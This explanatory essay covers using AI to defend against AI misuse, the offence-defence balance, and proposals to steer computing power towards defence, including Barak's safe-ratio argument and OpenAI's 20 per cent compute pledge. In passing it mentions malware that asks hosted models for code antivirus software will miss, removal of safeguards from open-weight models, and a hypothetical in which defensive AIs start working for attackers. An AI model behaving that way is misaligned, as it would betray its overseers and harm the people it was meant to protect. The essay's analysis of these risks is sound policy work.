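# Using AI to defend against AI misuse, and steering computing power towards defence

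## Attack, defence and computing power: the basic ideas

Using AI to defend against AI misuse means using AI systems to counter harm that other people try to do with AI. A criminal can use a model to look for a way into a hospital's network, and the hospital's technicians can use the same model to look for it first. Proposals from governments, AI companies and researchers include keeping more computing power at work on defence than on attack, giving defenders early access to the strongest models, and funding monitoring and countermeasures. Fraud and faked images are misuse too, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, found little systematic data on how common or severe they are. The best-measured cases of defence come from computer security and biology.

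### Dual use and software flaws

A technology is dual-use when the same ability can serve both protection and harm. A clear example is searching software for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use. Bengio and colleagues describe how Big Sleep, a Google AI system that does this, found a critical vulnerability in a widely used database engine. Flaws of this type can let an intruder take control of a computer. The same search works for defenders and attackers. A defender reports the flaw to the software's maker, who writes a patch (a change to the program that repairs the flaw), whereas an attacker builds an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to attack a system.

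A patch protects only those who install it, so a flaw stays useful to attackers long after its repair. Once a flaw is public it usually gets a CVE, an entry in the common register of disclosed software flaws. The entry helps defenders to see what they must repair, and it also shows attackers where to look: according to Bengio and colleagues, groups linked to states have used AI systems to analyse disclosed flaws. The worst case for a defender is a zero-day, a flaw that attackers are already using when it becomes publicly known. (Some writers use the word more widely, for any flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.)

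Because AI is dual-use, simple bans can hinder defenders. A company that trained its model to refuse every question about software flaws would also turn away the people who repair them. Defenders also need reliable tools, while attackers can try anything and keep what works. A hospital or a power company needs some assurance that an AI tool is reliable before using it on important systems, and there is no standard way to provide that assurance.

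### Compute, and who controls a model

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. During training, the developer shows the model an enormous number of examples and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers. Running the trained model takes more compute for each request, called inference compute. Models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or pieces of words, and companies price the use of their models by the token. The budget of a security team or a criminal gang therefore buys a certain amount of searching.

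How much computing power people buy matters because a model's abilities can still improve after training. Bengio and colleagues report large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science when developers let a model use more computing power for intermediate steps before it answers.

Whether anyone can stop a gang from using an AI model depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, where the provider can monitor requests, refuse them and close accounts. Security researchers have found experimental malicious programs that contact a hosted model during an attack to request code that antivirus software will miss. If the provider suspends the account, the program loses access to the model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its maker can neither monitor its use nor withdraw it. Users can also remove the safeguards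 trained into it.

Uplift is the extra ability, harmful or protective, that a person gains from using AI. To measure it, researchers give one group a model and another group only the internet, set both the same task and compare the results. In biology they can seldom use the task they worry about, because a study of how well novices make a weapon might itself break the law or a treaty. They use harmless substitutes instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria, so people can dispute how far the results apply to weapon-making.

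### The offence-defence balance

Attacking and defending rarely cost the same, so uplift to both sides does not cancel out neatly. The offence-defence balance, a concept from the study of war, compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to stop them. The Course Correct, a blog with a series of essays on misconceptions about the balance, expresses it as a ratio of the two costs and uses three invented countries to show how easily the ratio changes.

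Suppose Countryland wants half the territory of mountainous Nationplace. The invasion would cost three times what Nationplace must spend to hold the land, so the ratio of attack to defence costs is 3:1. Any ratio above one favours the defender. If Countryland wants all of Nationplace, the defenders must spread a small population across the whole country, and the ratio drops to 1:1. If Countryland instead attacks Stateground, which has long, exposed coasts, the attack costs only half as much as the defence, so the ratio is 1:2 and favours the attacker.

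In software, the number of targets can move the ratio much further. Suppose an exploit costs $50,000 to develop and a firm can keep it out for $10,000. For an attacker who wants only that firm, the ratio is 5:1. But if a thousand firms run the same program, an attacker willing to steal from any of them still pays the $50,000 only once. Keeping that attacker out everywhere costs the firms $10 million in total, so the ratio becomes 1:200. It can move back in the defenders' favour if the program's maker can repair every copy at once with a patch that installs itself.

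The ratio also changes when the attacker and defender swap roles. In the blog's example, Nationplace has built its forces for attack, so seizing half of Countryland would cost it a sixth of what Countryland would need for defence, a ratio of 1:6. Rivals who might each strike first have to weigh both ratios, and one measure from the literature on war multiplies them to get 3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2. The product is below one, so both countries have a reason to attack, even though the 3:1 ratio strongly favours defence. This problem does not arise when the attacker is a lone terrorist with a pathogen, because it is clear who is defending.

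Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) point out in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that a single AI system can favour attack in one field and defence in another. Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more therefore depends on the field, the attacker and the target. Even then, a spending ratio that favours the defender does not settle who wins. If an attacker must spend three times as much as the defender to succeed (3:1), one with four times the defender's money still gets through.

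### Slowing danger or speeding up protection

People have long tried to shift the balance between attack and defence. Sandberg's book chapter *Differential Technology Development* traces the attempt to the followers of Mo Zi in ancient China, who spread knowledge of siege defence to make aggressive war impractical. The modern version goes back to 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom named it differential technological development in *Existential Risks*.

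Bostrom argued that a technology with large commercial potential will probably get built somewhere even if it is banned, because the world has many independent powers and limited means of monitoring them. An imperfect ban is good enough for some technologies, such as chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a little cheating does little damage. But with a machine that can copy itself in the wild, a single breach could end humanity. Bostrom thought governments and funders could still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order, and should use that influence to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. In biology, that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

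He also considered advances that help attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, except when responsible countries make them and so gain a lead over their potential enemies. A model that finds software flaws for anyone who asks seems to be a neutral advance in this sense. The exception is the origin of later proposals to give chosen defenders access to such a model before others.

Twenty years later, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) restated the idea for policymakers and research funders. Its model was climate policy, through which governments had deliberately brought forward low-emission technologies to limit the damage from others. It asked funders and regulators to consider a whole portfolio of technologies, delaying or halting those that raise a risk and advancing three kinds that lower it. Sandberg, one of the paper's five authors,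 defines the three kinds in his chapter. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as locking devices do on nuclear weapons. Defensive technologies reduce the harm it can cause without changing it. Substitutes do the same job as the risky technology with less risk, as solar power does in place of coal. The method requires someone to foresee what a technology will do and then change its timing, and the paper found that both are only "sometimes viable".

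Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a more enthusiastic version of the idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, restated the aim as accelerating technology while concentrating on what improves the ability to defend rather than the ability to do harm.

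The main difference is how much emphasis to put on slowing dangerous technologies. Bostrom wanted to slow these and speed up protective ones, and Sandbrink and colleagues kept both aims. Buterin leans towards speeding up, as the blog post *Beyond Defensive Technology* observes, and his 2023 essay stresses the great harm of delaying technology. Sandberg leans the same way. None of the historical bans he reviews was completely effective, and bans did worst against things that are light, cheap to copy and in high demand. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict the spread of strong encryption and largely failed, because computer code crosses borders easily. Speeding up a protective technology is also easier to arrange than a ban, because it needs only one willing funder rather than agreement from nearly everyone.

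On AI itself, though, Bostrom and Buterin come close to swapping positions. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth getting early, arguing that it would help against other dangers. Buterin treats it as the main exception to his optimism. The news site ChainCatcher (2025) reported that his second essay proposed legal liability for those who build, deploy and use AI, and a worldwide "soft pause", built into industrial hardware, that could cut available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent. Such a pause would restrict AI far more than anything Bostrom suggested in 2002.

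### The trouble with sorting technologies

All of these versions assume that people can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones, and the most common objection is that often they cannot. *Beyond Defensive Technology* argues that the technologies we call defensive mostly preserve the status quo, and that whether this is good depends on what they preserve and for whom. Encryption protects dangerous biological data from thieves but also hides images of child abuse from the police. Even research on making AI models resist jailbreaks (tricks that bypass a model's safeguards) could help a dictator run surveillance models that the population cannot subvert.

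A successful defence can also do harm. Later in The Course Correct's story, Countryland builds impenetrable walls to keep Nationplace out. Stateground has a secret stock of contagious biological weapons that it has never dared to use for fear that the disease would come back across the border, but the walls remove that fear.

Sandberg concedes much of this and adds an example. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated the book and used it in designing the stealth bomber. But Sandberg replies that although such judgements are often unreliable, some cases are clear. Few people would hesitate to call solar power beneficial, or to call a new poison that lingers in the environment for decades harmful. Prediction is easier when the danger lies in a defining feature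 of the technology, as with research that makes a pathogen spread more readily, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. He also thinks that people who disagree about whether a technology is good overall disagree less about what would make it safer.

The reply works well for vaccines and patches but badly for AI models. Sandberg makes a similar point about general-purpose technologies, whose effects are so many and so hard to predict. Corsi and colleagues go further, arguing that whether an AI system serves attack or defence depends mostly on how people develop, deploy and control it, rather than on the technology itself. If they are right, we have to sort uses and users instead of technologies, and the defence-first idea still holds, but more narrowly. A developer cannot build a tool that finds flaws only for honest users, but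 it can decide who may run the tool, how early and with how much compute. If it publishes the model's weights, it gives up most of that choice on the day of release.

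## A proposal to keep defenders' compute ahead of attackers'

A developer that controls who runs its model, and with how much compute, still has to work out how much compute defenders need. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, proposed a way to think about this in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). He posted the essay in January 2025 on his blog and on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Part of the essay argues that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose aims conflict with ours. The reasoning applies equally to people who misuse AI, and the attackers Barak lists are criminals, terrorist groups and rogue states.

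Barak begins with North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs at least as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Two hundred years ago, a state with that arsenal might have ruled the world. Today North Korea is a pariah that ranks 178th in GDP per capita. Barak concludes that the damage a hostile actor can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's, not on its absolute power. A superintelligence with no rivals could destroy us, but one among many might not be able to.

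North Korea is a good example of relative power but a weaker example of safety. Other countries have contained it without managing to disarm it, partly because its government fears retaliation. A small group that nobody can identify, or whose members do not mind dying, has much less to fear, so defenders have to stop the attack itself.

To quantify relative power, Barak measures intelligence, to a first approximation, in units of compute. People can use compute to do harm, to ensure safety, or to do neutral work for profit. He argues that order survives at present because the resources societies put into policing, defence and other ways of keeping the peace dominate those attackers put into breaking it. AI lets both sides do more with the same resources, so the present order should last as long as protective use dominates harmful use.

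### The safe ratio

Barak allows that AI may not help both sides equally, in which case the "safe ratios" would change. He gives no formula, but the argument is easy to put as one. Let D be the compute at work on defence and A the compute at work on attack. Let d be the protection that defenders gain from each unit, and a the harm that attackers gain from each unit, on the same scale. Defence holds when

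D × d > A × a

or, dividing both sides by A × d, when

D / A > a / d.

The right-hand side is the safe ratio, the lead in compute that defenders must exceed.

Suppose attackers have 10 units of compute and defenders have 200, a ratio of 20 to 1. If it takes five units of defence to cancel one unit of attack, a/d is 5, so the defenders need more than 50 units and their 200 are enough. Now suppose someone discovers a technique that makes attacks five times as effective and does nothing for defence. Then a/d rises to 25 and the defenders need more than 250 units, so their 200 are no longer enough, even though neither side's compute has changed.

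Defenders can therefore work on either side of the inequality, and Barak called for both in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025). He wrote that the world can handle some bad AIs as long as the vast majority of inference compute runs AIs that obey responsible actors and people also work to tilt the balance towards the defender.

The formula treats a/d as a fixed number, but it seldom is. The exception that most favours defenders is encryption, where each extra bit in a secret key doubles the number of keys an attacker must try but adds little work for the user. If attackers acquire a million times more compute, users can cancel the gain by adding 20 bits. Barak calls this extremely lucky. If the attacker's work had grown only with the square of the user's, users would have needed to do a thousand times as much work to cancel the same gain. He adds that nobody yet knows how the reliability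 of AI systems will depend on the compute devoted to it.

Barak's earlier essay *The shape of AGI* (2023) raises another difficulty. It argued that the abilities of AI models grow roughly with the logarithm of compute, so a model 100 times larger is not 100 times better. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 100 times the compute of GPT-3.5, and Barak compared the difference between them to that between a college student and a high-school student. On a logarithmic scale, a 20-fold lead in compute is worth about two thirds of that difference. If each side's power grew this way, leads in compute would matter much less than the formula implies.

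The two essays are compatible for some kinds of work. The logarithm describes what happens when a developer makes one model bigger. A defender can also use compute to run more copies of the same model, and twenty times as many copies can check roughly twenty times as much software. The simple formula fits work that can be divided this way, but it fits poorly when one side of a contest needs an idea that no number of copies of the current model would find.

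### Neutral compute as a reserve

Suppose the world in the example has 1,000 units of compute, 790 of which do neutral work such as writing advertisements or designing bridges. When the safe ratio jumps to 25, the defenders are 50 units short. Switching a little over 6 per cent of the neutral compute to defence would cover this. A society with a large civilian economy can draw on a reserve that its attackers lack, much as a country at war can convert car factories to make tanks.

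The reserve helps only if it arrives in time. If s is the share of neutral compute N that people can switch before the attack succeeds, the condition becomes

D + sN > A × (a/d).

When s is zero, the 790 neutral units have no effect. The models in *The polarity problem*, a draft paper on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, depend on how long an attacker takes to develop an attack, how long the defender takes to develop the defence, and how far the defender lags behind. These times matter here too. Suppose an attack takes six months to prepare, and the defenders start two months late and need five months to develop their countermeasure. They finish a month too late. More compute helps only if it shortens the five months, which it may do for writing a patch but not for building a vaccine factory.

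Attackers can also gain neutral compute by renting or stealing it. At a safe ratio of 5, defenders must add five units for each unit attackers gain. In the example, attackers who took over 4 per cent of the neutral units would reduce the 20 to 1 lead to below 5 to 1. Keeping neutral compute away from attackers can therefore be worth more than adding to defenders' compute.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* raised the related worry that powerful AIs may be so alike that if one turns out misaligned, others will too, for the same reason. Compute that runs a defensive system counts towards D only while the system does what its owners want. If the AIs running on an eighth of the defenders' 200 units began working for the attackers, the defenders' lead would fall from 200 units against 10 to 175 against 35, which is exactly 5 to 1. This is why Barak's later version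 specifies AIs that are obedient to responsible actors, and not just a large amount of compute owned by respectable organisations.

### A constant share for safety

Barak also proposes constant allocation, in which "a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of compute" always goes to safety research, monitoring and mitigations. He contrasts this with temporal allocation, his name for a popular plan for making AI safe. Under that plan, developers would build an AI that is expert at AI research, use it to solve alignment (getting AIs to do what people intend), and only then deploy powerful AI and make money from it.

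For example, a company with 100 units of compute a month could spend all of them on safety for six months and then switch entirely to products, or it could spend 25 units a month on safety for two years. Both plans devote 600 units to safety. But under the first plan, the company has no safety compute left in month 20 to monitor how customers use its products or respond to a trick that criminals invented in month 19.

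He has two reasons for thinking the first plan will not work. The first is that there will be no quiet interval between the arrival of an AI that is an expert researcher and the wide use of powerful AI. AI abilities are uneven, industries adopt them at different speeds, and many companies in many countries compete to sell them. By the time a superhuman AI safety researcher exists, hospitals, banks and armies will already depend on AI. Barak's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) repeated the point that developers cannot wait for AI to solve alignment, because people will keep deploying it where more is at stake.

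His other reason is that safety depends on a lot of slow preparatory work that a brilliant idea cannot replace. Better methods of finding software flaws would help little if companies had not already built ways to send out patches that devices can verify and install. Even known repairs take a long time to spread. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method of computing a short fingerprint of a file, in 1996. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems were still using it in 2020. The MD5 case is also good evidence against relying on the neutral reserve, because for most of that time those systems lacked someone to replace the old method, and no amount of compute would have supplied that.

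Giving defenders a fixed share of compute does not by itself guarantee a safe ratio. If defenders always get 20 per cent of the world's compute and attackers always get 1 per cent, the lead stays at 20 to 1 as total compute grows. But if a new technique raises a/d from 5 to 25, the same 20 per cent is no longer enough. The proposal therefore depends on the fraction being "sufficiently high", and Barak names no percentage. He says that monitoring might need more inference compute than the work it monitors, which would mean using over half of all inference compute for monitoring. He also thinks resources should shift towards safety as AI becomes more capable, which suggests that the fixed fraction is a minimum.

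If the constant share is a minimum, the proposal also fits his view in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* that strengthening security and the capacity to develop vaccines before AI-enabled attacks arrive leaves everyone much better off. Some of the share should then go to the protections that take longest to build. He does not expect companies to set the share high enough on their own, because they compete to be first to market, while the rarest and worst harms take time to appear and fall on society as a whole. Someone else would have to require the spending or pay for it.

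### Attacks with no affordable defence

The most serious objection is that some attacks may have a safe ratio that no society can reach. In 2019 Bostrom proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that at some level of technology civilisation will be devastated if governments have only a limited ability to stop people from using that technology. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been harmless or mixed, but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it.

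Barak rejects the hypothesis. He argues that the advantage AI gives attackers is finite, and that as long as aligned superintelligences dominate, they will discover any dangerous technology first, leaving time to prepare. His example of such a technology is SILEX, a method that could make nuclear weapons cheaper to build. He also expects the damage from an attack to follow an S-shaped curve as the attacker's effort increases, so killing the last part of humanity would be extremely hard. As evidence that the effort required rises faster than the damage, he says that killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones.

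Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on the LessWrong version with the example of mirror bacteria. These would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, so the defences of plants and animals might fail to recognise them. Greenblatt thought that around 50 experts trying to cause as much damage as possible could in principle make them, and that releasing them would most likely kill the majority of humans. He also doubted the evidence from terrorism, suggesting that large attacks may be rare because terrorists gain little from extra deaths, not because the deaths are hard to cause.

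Barak replied that 5,000 experts preparing against such threats would have a good chance against 50 trying to carry them out, a lead of 100 to 1. Greenblatt thought that even 5,000 might be too few to keep more than 30 per cent of people from dying. People could manufacture antibiotics that work on mirror bacteria, he said, but these would not save most large plants, and he knew of no clear plan for a full defence. He guessed that the imbalance could be well over 100 to 1. If so, the worked example's 20 to 1 lead would be far too small.

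They also disagreed about the curve. Barak guessed that killing 99 per cent of the population would be at least ten times as hard as killing 90 per cent, while Greenblatt guessed about twice as hard. Greenblatt added that defeating an attacker who has killed 90 per cent of us would comfort few people. Barak agreed, and said he was no expert in biology and found such scenarios hard to argue about. Another commenter thought mirror bacteria were too hard to build and could eventually be countered. Still, the exchange turned a vague fear into a claim about a particular ratio, which biologists could investigate.

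Greenblatt also thought American intelligence agencies might stop a mirror-bacteria project quite easily if they tried. With sufficiently advanced technology, he thought, defence would not be at a great disadvantage, though it might require measures as drastic as having everyone live inside high-security laboratories. Buterin is optimistic about defence. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a fictional scenario of AI takeover, he imagines that by 2030 a wearable device could print and inject protection against any infection, but he too makes an exception for mirror life, conceding that his arguments about biology do not cover it.

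Aaron Scher, who works on AI governance, focused on the number of threats. He expects superintelligence to compress about a century of technological progress into five years and to produce many lethal inventions, each of which defenders must counter in time. If they had a 95 per cent chance against each of ten independent threats, their chance of surviving all ten would be about 60 per cent. Barak understood him to mean that the ratio defenders need is infinite. Scher answered that a finite ratio can still be too high to achieve. Deflecting an asteroid is physically possible, for example, but the people of 1825 could not have done it.

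The Course Correct argues that each conflict has its own balance, so facing several threats can also increase the lead defenders need. Suppose there are five fields, each with a safe ratio of 5, and defence prepared for one is useless in the others. The attackers can put all their 10 units into whichever field looks weakest, so the defenders need more than 50 units in every field, or more than 250 in all. A lead of 20 to 1 was ample for one field but is too small for five. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this the "many-to-one" problem and says it has often given offence the advantage.

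Richard Socher, an AI entrepreneur, draws the opposite conclusion in *AI Safety Paradox*. He assumes that any system has a large but finite number of weak points, and that intelligence keeps getting cheaper. If a system has 10,000 weak points and each costs $100 to find and close, complete protection costs $1 million. If the cost per weak point falls to $10, the total falls to $100,000. Once the defenders have closed the last weak point, the attackers' budget no longer matters. The argument works best for a program that seldom changes, because new versions bring new flaws. Socher also applies it to biological attacks, where it is much harder to believe that anyone could find and close every weak point.

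Barak answers the question of time by arguing that progress is gradual. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), a response to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he argues that a society that uses AIs will improve its defences as the AIs improve, and that smaller accidents will give warning of larger ones. A commenter replied that even if progress is gradual, there is still a difference between a failure you can learn from and one that kills you. Barak seems right about computer crime, since thefts and blackmail happen constantly and security teams learn from them, but an engineered pandemic might come without any smaller ones to learn from first.

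Defenders who discover a dangerous technology first may also help attackers acquire it. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* warns that developing an offensive technology makes adversaries more likely to develop it too, either because the details leak or because its existence proves that it can work.

### Skill, law and slow institutions

Compute measures an actor's power only if intelligence is what limits that actor. As Barak himself points out, a group that wants to spread a disease also needs materials, laboratory skill and time, and if these are scarce, extra compute adds little to the threat. Looking at Pearl Harbor, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, he judges that more intelligence would often have helped the defenders most. He adds that most such attacks did not serve the attackers' own aims, so better reasoning might also have led the attackers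 to call them off. On this view, a is small, d is large, and the safe ratio is low.

But defenders can also lack things other than compute. American and Israeli officials discounted warnings before the attacks of 2001 and 2023, and more analysis does not help people who ignore the analysis they have. Defenders must also obey the law, so a security team that finds a flaw in a hospital's network may not break in to repair it. The hospital has to agree, test the patch and find a night to install it, while the attacker needs no one's permission. If only a quarter of owners install a repair before the attack comes, 200 units of defensive compute protect no better than 50 would with full installation. In the example, this reduces the 20 to 1 lead to exactly 5 to 1, which leaves no margin.

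Barak's main evidence that institutions can move fast is COVID-19. Bostrom wrote in 2019, before governments had ordered whole populations to stay at home. Barak thinks governments could do this again, and distribute gas masks, while scientists worked on a solution. But COVID-19 was mild enough for essential workers to keep supplying food and power, and governments spent vastly more on their response than an attacker would need to spend on releasing a pathogen. Greenblatt thought the same response would not help much against mirror bacteria and could make matters worse.

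By 2026 Barak sounded less confident. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* calls society's lack of readiness the worst news in AI safety, and names biology and computer security among the areas where governments are failing to respond. He doubted that governments would use a pause in AI development well because "it is hard to overestimate government's capability for inaction". This is compatible with his earlier statement, since governments may do little before a crisis and act decisively during one. But defences that take years to build need governments to act before the crisis.

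### Who counts as an attacker

Barak gives no figures for the three uses of compute, and nobody has measured them. A company that rents out computers knows who its customers are but often not what they are doing. The provider of a hosted model can read the requests, but the same question about a software flaw may come from someone who wants to fix it or someone who wants to exploit it. Nobody keeps central records of how open-weight models are used on private machines. Barak's claim that protective use dominates harmful use today is plausible for spending on police and armies, but for compute it is an assumption.

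Better records would not settle which uses count as harmful, because uses can be as hard to classify as technologies. Barak notes in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* that an offensive weapon can serve in a defensive war. He suggests asking whether a technology would make the world more or less stable if everyone had it, including adversaries, and what would happen if malicious people got it. These questions help with weapons, but they help less with a surveillance system that its government calls policing and its critics call repression. Barak lists a surveillance state among the main dangers of obedient AI.

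The idea of a safe ratio doesn't work between rival states, because each counts its own military compute as defence and the other's as attack. If one side's ratio is 3 to 1, the other's is 1 to 3, so when safety requires a ratio above one, at most one of them can be safe. Barak seems aware of this, since he said in replies on LessWrong that he had in mind a dominance like that of the United States over North Korea, not the nuclear balance between the United States and Russia. The proposal therefore suits a broad coalition facing criminals, terrorists or an isolated state.

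The proposal still requires someone to hold the dominant share of compute. Barak hopes that control of compute, like control of money and weapons today, will lie largely with institutions that are at least somewhat accountable to the public. Another commenter expected the power of AI to be far more concentrated than that. A company or government with 95 per cent of all compute would easily have more than any attacker, but if it became the attacker itself, no defender could match it.

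### Testing the premises

Several of these premises can be tested, at least in computer security. Researchers can give an attacking team and a defending team the same model and the same software, vary how much compute each side gets, and record how large a compute lead the defenders need to start holding off the attackers. That measures a/d for one kind of target. Repeating the contest with ten times the compute on both sides would show whether the ratio stays constant, as the simple formula assumes. Researchers can also time how long a repair takes to reach the machines that need it, and could run a drill to see how quickly a provider can switch neutral compute to defence and whether the switch provides any protection.

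Measuring the three shares is harder. Providers could estimate them for hosted models by auditing samples of the requests they receive, but would have to guess for private machines. In biology, nobody can ethically stage a real contest between attackers and defenders, so researchers have to estimate the ratio by studying each threat and its countermeasures. No test can show that every future technology will have an affordable defence. Researchers can only examine the candidates one by one, as Greenblatt and Barak began to do with mirror bacteria.

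## Pledges, credits and rules that steer compute

Competing companies are unlikely to put enough compute into defence on their own, so someone has to steer it there or keep it away from attackers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that control over compute lets governments do three things: know who develops and uses advanced AI (visibility), stop those who break the rules (enforcement), and influence who builds which AI systems and when (allocation). A government could use allocation to move compute towards defensive work and away from harmful work.

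### Why chips are easier to control than software

Anyone who has downloaded an algorithm or a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, and deleting the original leaves the copies intact. A chip is a physical object that performs a limited number of operations per second, so capacity that one person is using is unavailable to anyone else. Whoever holds the chip can shut others out by disconnecting it. Most users rent chips from a cloud provider, a company that lets customers run programs on its computers over the internet, and the provider can cut them off at any time.

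An inspector can also count chips and measure their speed and memory. Large collections are hard to hide, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that may draw over 100 megawatts. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023. Few companies make the chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

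These advantages are smaller for smaller operations. Running one copy of a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it, and Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on compute work less well against small users, especially when the weights are public. They would exempt small-scale computing from the rules, partly to protect privacy.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

OpenAI made the best-known attempt to reserve compute for safety. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. OpenAI listed misuse as separate work, so the pledge did not cover defence against criminals, but it is the best evidence of what can happen to a promise of this kind.

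Within a year the team no longer existed. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune that it had never received anything close to the promised share (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). They said its compute came out of the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. They all spoke anonymously, but Leike wrote publicly after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

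OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. Later in 2024 it told a group of US senators that it was keeping the commitment, which it said had always applied to safety work across the company, not to one team. The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. However, OpenAI had promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than safety in general.

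The wording of the promise makes the dispute hard to settle. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent at first with most of it at the end. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI still has time to keep the promise if the last reading is right.

The promise also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units and the company has 1,000 four years later. Twenty units would satisfy the pledge but make up only 2 per cent of the new total. Under Barak's constant fraction, the commitment would have grown to 200 units.

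### Pledging cognitive work instead of chips

Even a clear share of chips can be worth less than it seems. A safety team might receive a fifth of the chips but have only last year's model to run on them. A later proposal would have developers pledge part of their "cognitive assets", meaning all the tokens their models can generate in a given period and how useful those tokens are. The number of tokens depends mainly on compute, and their usefulness depends on the model.

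Under this proposal, developers would spend the pledged share on aligning AI, designing policies for it and building defensive technology in fields such as computer security and biology. The proposal therefore covers misuse, which OpenAI's pledge did not. A company could write the commitment into its charter or give the pledged share to a separate safety body. The Superalignment team had no such protection. Kahn's sources said that once Sutskever left, nobody on the team had enough influence to get it more compute.

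A company that gives away valuable tokens still risks falling behind rivals that sell theirs. To address this, the proposal would have the leading companies make the commitment together through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum. A company could also easily overstate what it had given, because there is no agreed way to measure how useful a token is, whereas anyone with access can count chips.

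### How outsiders could verify a pledge

Nobody can verify a company's pledge without seeing how it used its chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute and that independent auditors check the reports. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, which wants to slow the development of the most advanced AI. He argues that almost any limit on AI research needs such reports, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

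*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of such a report, in which an imaginary company spends 64 per cent of its compute on making models more capable, 19 per cent on serving customers, 4 per cent on other research and 4 per cent on safeguard classifiers. Classifiers are models that flag requests or answers that look harmful, so this entry is the most directly relevant to misuse. In a second version of the report, the company cuts capability research to 19 per cent and raises the classifiers' share to 11 per cent.

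To produce these figures, the company would log each job's chip-hours, along with details such as the type of work, the user and the model. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method would not hold up if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, auditors could roughly confirm a 20 per cent pledge, but they could not reliably tell a company that uses 4 per cent of its compute for classifiers from one that uses none.

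Even accurate logs would not settle what counts as safety research, because much of it also makes models more capable. To address this, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring companies to publish the results, and most of the code, from any compute they count towards a safety minimum. A company that used this compute to improve its products would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. The minimum would start at around 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and could later rise to about 25 per cent.

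Publication suits alignment research better than defence against misuse. A security team can't publish a list of unrepaired flaws, and a full description of a misuse classifier would help people evade it. The proposal lets auditors approve exceptions case by case, but defensive work would need so many that the auditors would again have to judge what each project was for.

On 6 December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that leading AI developers had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Those auditors could check a compute pledge if the companies gave them the logs.

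### Buying compute for defenders

Governments can also pay for defenders' compute directly. In January 2024 the United States began piloting its National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on computers contributed by public agencies and companies. Britain's Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer with 5,448 Nvidia chips, came into full service in July 2025. Sastry and colleagues estimate that training and deploying an advanced model takes tens of thousands of chips, so Isambard-AI cannot match a leading developer's computing power. It could still run trained models to search large amounts of software for flaws. Both programmes serve science in general, so only the computing time spent on protective work adds to defence.

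Credits for hosted models, such as those Anthropic gives to selected defenders, let recipients use a model without running a supercomputer, and that model can be stronger than any they could download. But recipients depend on the provider, which can change the terms or withdraw the model. Grants can also pay for the laboratories and equipment that biological defence needs.

If the total supply of compute is fixed for now, extra compute for safety has to come from some other use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Taking compute from capability research delays each new ability, which gives safety research more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. Taking it from customers causes no delay but gives them less service now. In Gan's model,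 which option does less harm depends on how much customers would gain once the period of rapid development ends.

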